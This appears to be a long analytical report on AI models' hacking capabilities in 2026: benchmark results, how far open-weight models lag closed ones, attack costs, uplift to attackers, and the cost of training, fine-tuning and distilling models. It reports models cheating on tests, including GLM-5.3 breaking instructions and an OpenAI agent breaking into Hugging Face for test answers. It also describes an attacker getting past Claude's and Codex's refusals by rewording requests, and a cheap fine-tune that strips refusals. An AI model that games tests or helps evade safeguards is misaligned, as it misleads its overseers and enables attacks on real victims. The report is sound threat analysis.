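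A perfect score mostly shows that the benchmark has become too easy. *GPT-6 Astra*, by the consultancy noze, notes that OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and the model scored 39.0% on that version. On ExploitGym, a harder benchmark, it scored 42.4%. The new vulnerabilities may be more difficult to exploit, or the model's training data may have included public discussion of the old ones, in which case part of the perfect score came from memory. The lower score is still bad news for defenders, because an attacker needs only one working exploit, and recent vulnerabilities are the ones that the fewest organisations have fixed.

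The test results alone are therefore enough to show that the February assessment is out of date. The ransomware operation that a model carried out by July and the unattended campaign that Google reported in November also show this.

### How open-weight models perform

AISI's July study covers two open-weight models from China, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On the 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. This held at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

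Both did worse on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which left it about level with Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress on the range than Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even at release. By that comparison, V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the best models. The 4-to-7-month figure is best read as applying only to the leading open-weight model.

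AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a run stalled because the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it had the skill but lost track of a long plan. A better agent framework could help with the second problem, so how soon an attacker might get past the obstacle depends on which problem caused it.

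The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested GLM-5.2 and also found its hacking skill similar to that of Opus 4.6. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

#### Kimi K3

In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, first as a hosted model and later as open weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it clearly above GLM-5.2 and well below the best closed models. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

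Kimi K3 completed the whole test in one of its ten attempts. The two strongest closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if told to and given a foothold.

If an agent succeeds in one attempt out of ten and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, and 22 attempts raise that to 90%. But ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate below 1% or above 40%. In a real network, each failed attempt might also alert someone.

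The exploit results show a wider gap. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3's score was all partial credit, as it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the most capable models averaged 20. In July, then, the leading open-weight developers had a model that could sometimes get through a weak network, but none that could turn a browser flaw into a complete attack.

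#### GLM-5.3

That changed within weeks, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures skill at finding known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored lower. Z.ai thought GLM-5.3 was capable enough that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it worked on safety.

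Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had done in April. They have some stake in the finding, since they work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had kept Mythos Preview from general release partly because it expected such skills to spread.

A controlled experiment by Epoch AI, an independent research group, provides stronger support. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. Its maker, Mozilla, publishes security fixes some time before they reach users. GLM-5.3 worked out the underlying flaws from these fixes and produced working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to open a web page.

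Given information about a known flaw in a major browser, an open-weight model released in August could turn it into a working attack. Kimi K3 failed a test of the same kind of task, though that test used a different browser and different scoring.

GLM-5.3's scores should be interpreted with caution. Irregular tested the model and found that some of its multistage attacks succeeded, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that it also broke instructions to get results. A test that checks only the final answer gives full marks even if the model cheated to get it. The problem is not limited to Chinese or open-weight models, since the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July was also trying to get a test's answers.

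### What a run costs

AISI also compared prices. At the prices developers advertised in July, a run on The Last Ones that used all 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy nearly two GLM-5.2 runs or 71 DeepSeek runs.

DeepSeek V4-Pro made the least progress of the four, and more runs do not necessarily mean more successes. Having 71 attempts helps if it fails through bad luck or an early wrong turn, but not if it lacks some skill, because it will then get stuck at the same place every time.

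AISI's other comparison avoids this difficulty by including only short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, or about 40% as much. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. The FBI named low cost as one reason DeepSeek is popular among people who use ARTEX for attacks.

Price hardly matters to an attacker with one valuable target. Zero Energy cost a median of $168 to solve with GPT-6.2 Astra, while a human expert at $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for the 20 hours that The Last Ones requires. Price matters much more to someone who attacks indiscriminately, because using a full 100 million tokens on each of 10,000 targets would cost about $850,000 with Opus and $11,900 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

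These are list prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers. Attackers who run a model privately pay for hardware and electricity instead, and those who steal someone else's access, as in one of the operations Amazon described, pay nothing.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

Published estimates of the capability lag range from about two months to ten.

The research group Epoch AI has separately estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking and in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking and performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a May estimate that the gap had averaged four months since the start of the year.

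The most recent estimate also concerns general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) used an index that puts old and new models on a common scale. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

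| Source | Model and ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open-weight models of January to September 2025, hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5, hacking | 5.7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
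| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

Part of the disagreement is about the date on which the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release but 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed and no better open-weight model had appeared. A lag measured to the current date grows by a day every day and drops suddenly when a stronger open-weight model comes out, so a figure taken on release day is the most favourable one for open-weight models.

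Researchers also disagree about which closed models to count. Raschka counts only those available to the public, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The choice makes a large difference in hacking, where Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected users. The lag is longer when measured from the first model to have a skill than from the first such model that anybody could buy.

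The measured gap also depends on whether a test's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 general benchmarks, found open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, and distillation may also copy a closed model's answers to familiar questions better than its skill at new ones. AISI uses its own short tasks and ranges, but ExploitBench and CyberGym are public, so high scores on those two should be trusted a little less.

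A model's lag depends on the standard used. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in July, about three months after Mythos Preview first did, so its lag is about three months if a single completion is enough. It had not caught up with the spring's closed models in completing The Last Ones reliably or in producing a full exploit on ExploitBench.

Sources disagree on whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in other skills. Epoch AI's two estimates suggest that they are. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from February in hacking but only one from the previous December in overall ability. The two groups used different tests and looked at different models, on either side of a sharp rise in hacking skill. AISI recorded some of its largest ever jumps in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 only had to match models from before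 that rise. For the lag to stay at four months, the open-weight models of late summer had to improve by as much, and a model that improved by less would still match only closed models from before April. AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether they would succeed.

A short lag can therefore still mean a large difference in skill. Just after closed models improve sharply, an open-weight model might be four months behind and unable to do the most dangerous things they can. A model might also be ten months behind and hardly any worse, if the best closed models have been improving slowly.

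The best-supported estimate is that the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have narrowed that gap, but a general capability score isn't enough to tell, because developers can train hacking skill separately, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. If the same lag applied to the Zero Energy test range, counting from GPT-6.2 Astra's release in mid-November, an open-weight model would solve it between March and June 2027. The date could be earlier, because the older GPT-6 Astra can also solve it. These projections assume that open-weight developers keep up their pace and continue to publish their best models.

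### What the tests leave out

The Last Ones has nobody monitoring the network, no security software to block attacks, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. UK AISI and CAISI list these as differences from real conditions, along with the fact that the designers built in a route to success. A completed run is good evidence that an agent could attack a vulnerable, unmonitored network, but much weaker evidence that it could attack a bank with a security team on duty all night.

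The most important of these omissions is probably the risk of being detected. Scores on Irregular's evasion tests barely changed between two generations of OpenAI's models, and the NCSC found that the frameworks attackers use now are easy to detect. An agent that always finishes an unmonitored range might fail often if the first alarm ended the run. But an alarm only helps if somebody responds in time, as the fast intrusions in the FBI's alert showed.

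Real networks also vary far more than tests do. All 41 vulnerabilities in ExploitBench are in a single piece of software. A real company may run an old payroll system, a supplier's portal that no current employee understands and programs whose authors have left. Some of these would confuse an agent trained on common software, and others would be easier to break into than anything on a test range. The Last Ones also starts with a foothold inside the network, so it does not test how an attacker gets in. Agents in South Korea did get in, through neglected websites.

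Other features of the tests make agents look weaker than they would be if an attacker used them. AISI did little to tune the open-weight models in its July study, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. An attacker with the weights can fine-tune a model for hacking and choose an agent framework that suits it. Agents also get no human help during test runs, whereas a criminal can step in when an agent gets stuck, which might help it get much further.

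Tests measure whether a model can break into one particular network, but most criminals don't care which company they rob and can try hundreds. A success rate that looks poor in a test may therefore be enough for them. Spies who need a particular ministry's files can't switch targets, so reliability and stealth matter much more to them.

The testers turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full skill, so the joint assessment of Kimi K3 compared it with versions of American models that most customers never get. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For a criminal who signs up for a hosted model, an open-weight model that is a few months behind may already be more capable than a closed one, because the closed model may refuse or report the request.

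## Who gains most: beginners, criminal groups or states?

Beginners have gained the most compared with what they could do before. Criminals who already know how to turn a break-in into money can probably do more harm with the same agents. The gain to states is the hardest to judge because they can run models without outsiders seeing.

A test score measures only the agent, whereas uplift also depends on what was holding the user back. Beginners lack skill, so for them uplift means completing break-ins they could not otherwise have managed. Criminal groups have skilled members or can hire them, but such people are scarce and expensive, so an agent mostly helps these groups attack more victims with the same labour. States already have money, staff and patience. They gain if an agent lets their specialists run more operations, reach better-defended targets or leave less evidence of who was responsible.

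Fear of being caught restrains everyone, and agents can weaken or strengthen it. Someone who works alone with an agent has no accomplices to inform on them, but the agent's logs may record everything they asked for.

### One beginner and 14 companies

The fullest account of a beginner comes from OALABS, a group of security researchers who recovered one attacker's sessions with AI agents. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker had broken into somebody's server and copied Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex onto it. The server's owner noticed, downloaded his entire working folder and gave it to the researchers. It held more than 1,000 sessions, including his instructions and the models' written reasoning and warnings. The copy of Claude Code had belonged to a software developer, and the folder contained other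 stolen copies, so he was probably running the agents at other people's expense.

His instructions were often short and vague. He would name a target, and Claude would look for exposed services, identify likely vulnerabilities, write and test exploits, and collect data. The researchers concluded that the agent supplied much of the structure and technical work that he seemed unable to provide himself. The sessions document break-ins at at least 14 companies.

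Claude raised only nine policy warnings and Codex one, about one for every 100 sessions. The attacker presented the work as authorised and could usually get past a model's objection by rewording the request. Most of the warnings came late, when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. Both models often identified this as something a legitimate tester would not ask, but he eventually got a list of suggestions. Nothing in the sessions confirms that he earned any money, although they might not have recorded a sale.

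He was also bad at hiding his identity. He asked Claude to improve his CV, which gave his full name and education, and later confirmed his home internet address to Claude. The researchers believe he is a young man in Ethiopia.

This is strong evidence of uplift for one person, because the sessions show what the attacker did and what the AI did. In most reports of AI-assisted attacks, readers can't tell these apart. The South Korean bank hacks, where CrowdStrike also recovered an attacker's sessions, provide similar evidence. But both attackers were discovered partly because they were careless, and neither case shows how many other beginners tried the same thing and failed.

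### What 832 banned accounts have in common

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed a much larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the research organisation MITRE. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding together scores for the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible impact.

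The median account had used Claude for 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues suggest that five years ago such a range might have indicated an experienced, well-funded team, but they conclude that it no longer distinguishes skilled attackers. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so one explains about 7% of the variation in the other. The correlation between technical skill and the risk score was similar, at 0.28. GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group that Anthropic caught in September 2025, received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts.

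The conclusion is plausible, but the study has no comparison group from before AI. It also counts what people used the model for, whether or not the attack worked. A beginner can ask for help with 16 techniques in an afternoon. The riskiest accounts differed from the rest in using the model inside a network they had already entered. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move from one machine to another, and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Far more, 69%, used it to prepare tools, mostly malware.

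The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues saw more people with low or moderate skill asking for help during live break-ins as well as before them. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The sample leaves out everyone whom Anthropic did not catch, and it includes only accounts with enough detail to classify. Most importantly, the risk score does not measure uplift, because nobody tested what the same people could have done without Claude.

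*Keep going bro, you've got this*, from Cisco's security research arm Talos, uses a sample that did not depend on a developer's bans. It draws on logs that attackers' AI tools had left behind, and describes people using models to write malicious software, some of it very sophisticated. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) adds that hackers of all skill levels were developing attacks and finding vulnerabilities this way, mostly with closed models. The preference for closed models may partly reflect Talos' sample, which included logs from Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. People who leave their logs exposed are also unlikely to be the most careful attackers. Still, two samples with different biases both suggest that use of these tools is not confined to either beginners or experts.

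### Criminal groups and the price of labour

For criminals who could already break in, AI agents mainly save labour. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause), several criminals seeking money and a state spy, who each kept up a campaign against multiple victims. Anthropic estimates that each campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, and Amazon's investigators reached a similar conclusion about small groups using ARTEX.

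To make money from a break-in, a ransomware group has to negotiate with victims, collect payments and launder them, and a data thief has to find buyers. The beginner in the OALABS case broke into at least 14 companies and then had to ask Claude what to do with the results. An established group already knows how to profit from additional break-ins, so an agent may enable it to cause more additional harm than a beginner would, even if it gains less skill. This is an inference, because no one has published figures for criminal income with and without agents.

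Criminal groups can also sell their capabilities to others. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC expected skilled criminals to find ways around models' safeguards and offer AI hacking tools as a service to novices, hacktivists and hackers for hire. The FBI has since found a commercial edition of ARTEX, which shows there is a market for such tools, though not necessarily a criminal one.

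Extra labour from agents is most useful in routine attacks. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still relied on known flaws, stolen credentials and deceiving people. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways: through a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or a remote access service. Agents can exploit these openings more often without any new method. But criminals were using all four before agents existed, so an increase in attacks is not necessarily due to AI. The figures also stop just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in the autumn.

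### What states stand to gain

One argument is that an intelligence agency has far more possible targets than specialists to attack them, and agents let one specialist supervise several operations. The public evidence supports this argument best. GTG-1002 could go after many organisations because people had only a handful of decisions to make. However, few of the attempts succeeded, and current agents are noisy, which is a particular problem for spies.

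Agents might also make attacks easier to deny. Governments have long used contractors and tolerated criminal gangs, partly for their labour and partly to distance themselves from what they do. An agent could let a small contractor carry out an operation that once needed a government unit, so a state could delegate more. But a state with enough agents could also delegate less, because it would need fewer outsiders, any of whom might talk or be arrested.

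There is little evidence on contractors. Published accounts of state-linked attacks with agents describe the targets and methods, but give little indication of whether officials or hired hackers carried out the attacks. The NCSC forecast that the commercial intrusion industry, which sells hacking tools and services, would add AI to its products. This would give governments more to buy, but the forecast did not address deniability.

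A narrower claim is better supported, that investigators now find it harder to tell state attackers from others. They used to treat sophistication as a sign of a well-resourced group, but Anthropic found that it no longer reliably indicates who is responsible. Popular frameworks add to the difficulty, because a spy and a thief who both use ARTEX may leave similar traces. In a South Korean case, CrowdStrike could not confirm the attacker's identity even with the attacker's own session records.

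But using a hosted model leaves the provider with a record, as GTG-1002's use of Claude did. A state that wants to deny its attacks therefore has a strong reason to run its own model.

In its 2025 forecast, the NCSC expected that only highly capable states, with enough money, good training data and expertise, would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. It thought attackers who could fine-tune models or build "sovereign" ones, meaning models under a state's own control, would get better at finding zero-days. Groups linked to states do use models where providers can't monitor them. Google found that UNC6508 had run an open-weight model on systems it had broken into, though this is not evidence that any state has a secret model better than the public ones.

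GTG-1002's use of Claude in September 2025 is weak evidence that it had no equally good model at home, since it would then have had little reason to risk discovery by an American company. But one group may not have access to everything its government owns, and more than a year has passed since then. Outsiders would expect to see very little whether or not these models existed, so the lack of public cases is hardly evidence against the argument.

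### Does the framework matter more than the model?

Guru and colleagues think GTG-1002 stood out because of how it used its agent framework to link the stages of an attack. They expect frameworks to become the main difference between dangerous attackers and the rest. If they are right, restricting the best models would miss much of what makes an attacker capable.

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, tried to separate the two contributions. They wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine vulnerabilities in it. A group of agents then searched for the vulnerabilities, all running on a model with 1.2 billion weights, which is small enough for a laptop. The full framework gave the agents rules for spotting suspicious code, hand-made test inputs and a tool that detects crashes, and with it they found all nine in about four minutes.

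When the researchers then removed the hand-made inputs, the rules and a step that tidied up the results, the same model triggered none of the nine vulnerabilities. It pointed to the right line of code for two of them, but correctly named the type of flaw for only one.

| Set-up, with the same small model | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Full framework | 9 of 9 |
| Without the hand-made parts, counting lines correctly identified | 2 of 9 |
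| Without the hand-made parts, counting crashes triggered | 0 of 9 |

The contrast is real, but it is weak evidence about the agents that criminals use. Conventional software did nearly all the work in the full set-up, and the only discovery credited to the model duplicated one that another part of the system had already made. Riegler and colleagues had also improved the framework over five versions against the same nine flaws, so a perfect score was close to inevitable. They present the experiment as a case study and accept that it does not generalise. They argue that a score for a model and framework together should not be credited to the model alone. They do not claim that frameworks matter more than models, since they never tried a larger model.

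They also cite a study of larger systems, AgentFlow, which suggests that frameworks matter for strong models too. On 89 computer tasks, one model's success rate ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the framework. When AgentFlow automatically redesigned a framework around an open-weight model, the system found ten zero-days in a widely used web browser. That search took a week on 192 specialised chips, more computing power than a beginner would have.

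Changing the model can also greatly improve results. The research prototype cochise reportedly improved many times over with newer models, and AISI's Zero Energy range went from never solved to always solved with a change of model. A good framework can get more out of a weak model, but it can't supply every skill the model lacks. The public evidence doesn't show whether the model or the framework matters more in general.

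Riegler and colleagues consider the objection that restricting models should still hold back the typical attacker, because building a good framework takes expertise. Their own framework took months of work, and the small model was nearly useless without it. They reply that policy is aimed mainly at state-aligned groups and organised crime, which have always had frameworks, and that anyone can use a framework once somebody publishes it.

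The rapid spread of ARTEX supports the second part of the reply, but the first part works against the larger claim. If the most dangerous attackers can already build any framework they want, someone else's better framework adds little for them, and the model is more likely to limit them. That is a reason to take these groups' access to models more seriously. Riegler and colleagues partly accept this, since they call restrictions on models necessary but insufficient. Published frameworks probably make the most difference to people who could never have written one.

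### How the NCSC changed its forecast

The NCSC has tried to predict these gains since January 2024, when its *Impact of AI on cyber threat* forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. The NCSC's later assessments, which look ahead to 2027 and 2028, use fixed terms such as "unlikely" and "highly likely" to express ranges of probability.

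The NCSC published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, its assessment to 2028, alongside its annual review on 3 November 2026. O'Sullivan (2026) summarises the assessment's main judgements in *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*.

| Subject | May 2025, looking to 2027 | November 2026, looking to 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely, and skilled people will have to stay involved | Attackers will mainly speed up and expand existing techniques rather than hand over whole attacks |
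| States | Only highly capable states will get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations | China, Russia and other states are highly likely to use AI routinely |
| Criminals | Criminal use is highly likely to grow, with novices improving from a low base | Criminal gangs are highly likely to use AI to work at greater scale and more efficiently |
| Critical infrastructure | If defences lag, there is a realistic possibility that critical systems become more vulnerable | A ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware is highly likely |

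The agency's warning about critical infrastructure changed most clearly. In 2025 it described a possible weakness, and in 2026 it predicted a particular kind of attack with much more confidence. It also went from asking which states could make the most of AI to expecting several to use it routinely. These judgements are compatible, because states can use AI routinely without using it in advanced ways. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports that the agency considers China the best placed to use AI against British infrastructure.

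The NCSC's view of how AI helps attackers changed much less. In both assessments, it expects people to remain involved and existing techniques to improve. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents but did not attribute it to new kinds of attack. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) adds that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups are trying to achieve.

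The agency's 2025 forecast was right that capable tools would reach many more people. It was also broadly right about what novices would do, since the OALABS attacker mostly gathered data from whatever he could get into, although "from a low base" gave little hint that one novice might breach 14 companies. The forecast now looks too cautious about automation. The agency thought a fully automated advanced attack was unlikely before 2027, but the unattended attack that Google reported in November comes close to one. It may not count as "advanced", because the victims appear to have been ordinary websites rather than well-defended targets.

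Google announced that attack 13 days after the NCSC published its new assessment. The Zero Energy results followed on 1 December, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency calling them "a significant step up in cyber capability". Within a month, these events had cast doubt on the prediction that attackers will mostly keep people involved until 2028. It may still hold for most attacks, because a criminal who can steal enough by supervising an agent has little reason to build a system that needs no supervision.

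## How hard is it to build or copy a capable model?

Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while adapting a published one can cost a few thousand. A group that wants its own model can also distil one from a competitor's hosted service, or steal the weights.

### Training from nothing

Researchers measure the size of a training run by how many calculations the computers perform. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's figures, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the largest, at an estimated 940 septillion calculations (9.4 × 10²⁶). OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google trained the seven largest models on the list. Epoch AI has no figure for about half of the 1,102 models it considers notable, including many of the newest, so Anthropic may be missing from the top only because nobody has a good estimate for its recent models. The number of calculations in the largest runs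 has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The cost has risen more slowly. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the most expensive training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. Such estimates spread the price of the chips over their working life and count only the run's share, so a newcomer who had to buy the chips would need far more money upfront.

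An older study by Epoch AI attributed 47 to 67% of development cost to hardware, 29 to 49% to research staff and 2 to 6% to energy. It projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A criminal group would also struggle to hire the staff, because few people have managed a run of this size.

The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that these runs made up less than half of what OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent on computing for research. Most of the rest went to work such as experiments and earlier attempts. Published training costs can therefore be misleading. DeepSeek gave a figure of $5.6 million for its V3 model. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI object in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting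 Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that this figure leaves out the true cost of the training data, which they say DeepSeek took from American models.

A training run on this scale is also hard to hide because of the chips, electricity and data centre it needs. There is no public sign of a criminal group attempting one.

### How fast the cost of training falls

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer calculations, so a model that only the richest companies can afford to build today will be cheaper to match later. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. The estimate is based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

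Suppose a model costs $500 million to train today. If the cost falls in proportion to the computing power needed for the same performance, then after *t* months a model that performs as well will cost $500 million × 2^(−*t*/8.4) to train. After three years, or about 4.3 halvings, it will cost about $26 million.

| Halving time | Cost after one year | Cost after three years | Time until it costs $1 million |
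|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | $79 million | $2 million | 3.4 years |
| 8.4 months | $186 million | $26 million | 6.3 years |
| 14.3 months | $280 million | $87 million | 10.7 years |

The starting price is only an illustration, and the example assumes that progress continues at its 2012–2023 rate. It also assumes that the price of computing power stays constant, but chips improve, so the real cost would probably fall faster. On the other hand, the example leaves out the cost of staff, data and failed attempts, and it assumes that the newcomer knows the latest methods, many of which companies keep secret. The rate describes general performance at predicting text. Nobody has published an equivalent rate for hacking skill, which can rise suddenly when a developer trains a model for it.

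Other estimates of the rate differ widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold for the yearly fall in computing power needed. At threefold, the $500 million model would cost about $19 million after three years. At sixtyfold, it would cost about $2,300, though it seems very unlikely that such a rate could last that long.

It is hard to tell when two models are equally capable, because old and new models have seldom been tested on the same benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.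 Researchers can then compare how much computing power equally capable models needed. Ho and colleagues found faster progress than earlier studies had, though their results were broadly consistent with those studies. They acknowledge that a single number hides specialisation, so a model with an ordinary *C* could still be unusually good at hacking.

Small groups may also benefit less than large companies from efficiency gains, which are usually quoted for big training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a 22,000-fold gain over ten years for such runs, but perhaps only 20-fold for very small runs of about 10¹⁶ calculations. Runs that small can't produce a useful hacking agent, so the comparison doesn't establish the gain at the $1 million scale, but it suggests that the bottom rows of any such projection are optimistic for a newcomer with little hardware. Most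 of the measured gain also came from one design change, the adoption of the transformer network, and nobody can predict when the next invention of that size will come.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the price of using AI at a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. This makes attacks cheaper to run, but the cost for a group to train its own model is falling more slowly.

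If the required computing power keeps shrinking, training runs will eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. *The Closing Window* describes the extreme case, in which someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. On the central estimate above, the cost of training a model that takes $500 million today won't fall even to $1 million for more than six years. But attackers don't need today's best model, and they can usually get a recent one without training anything.

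### Fine-tuning an open-weight model

Fine-tuning is cheap because another organisation has already paid for the expensive original training run, which uses trillions of tokens of text to teach the model language, programming and a great deal about how computers work. Fine-tuning only has to adjust the result. Common methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of extra ones, which reduces the hardware needed. For many jobs, a competent engineer can rent enough hardware by the hour.

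Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that congressional investigators cite an estimate of $4,400 for a change that removed most refusals from Z.ai's newest open-weight model. Legitimate companies fine-tune models for ordinary business purposes. Airbnb uses a fine-tuned model to summarise roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot AI.

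Fine-tuning works best when it draws out or redirects an ability the base model nearly has. It can teach a specialist vocabulary, a preferred way of working or the use of a particular tool. It is much less likely to give a small model the broad knowledge and reliability of a large one, and too much training on a narrow task can damage other skills. If a laptop-sized model loses track of a plan after five steps, training it on more examples of attacks will probably not enable it to complete a 32-step attack.

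The limit depends on how much further training a group can afford. Practice like Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 can add real skill because the model learns from whether each attempt worked. But it requires many attempts, realistic exercises and more computing power than a simple fine-tune. Training examples are often harder to get than hardware. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, called finding or creating useful training data a major element of leading AI development.

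Almost nobody can notice fine-tuning. To the website that hosts the weights, a download looks the same whoever makes it, and the training can run on private machines. Composer 2 was a commercial product with many users, yet the public learned what it was built on only after an independent developer identified the base model. A criminal's private fine-tuned model would be much harder to find.

### How distillation works

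Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers. Google researchers introduced it in 2015 for image and speech recognition, as Toner recounts. In the original form, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible answer, which contain more information than the answer alone. A customer with hosted access usually sees only text, but a student can still learn from it, especially if it includes the teacher's reasoning steps.

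Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The practice is disputed when developers distil a competitor's model against its terms of service, often through false accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently so that another model could learn to reason in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning. In 2025, Google saw such attempts from private companies and researchers around the world.

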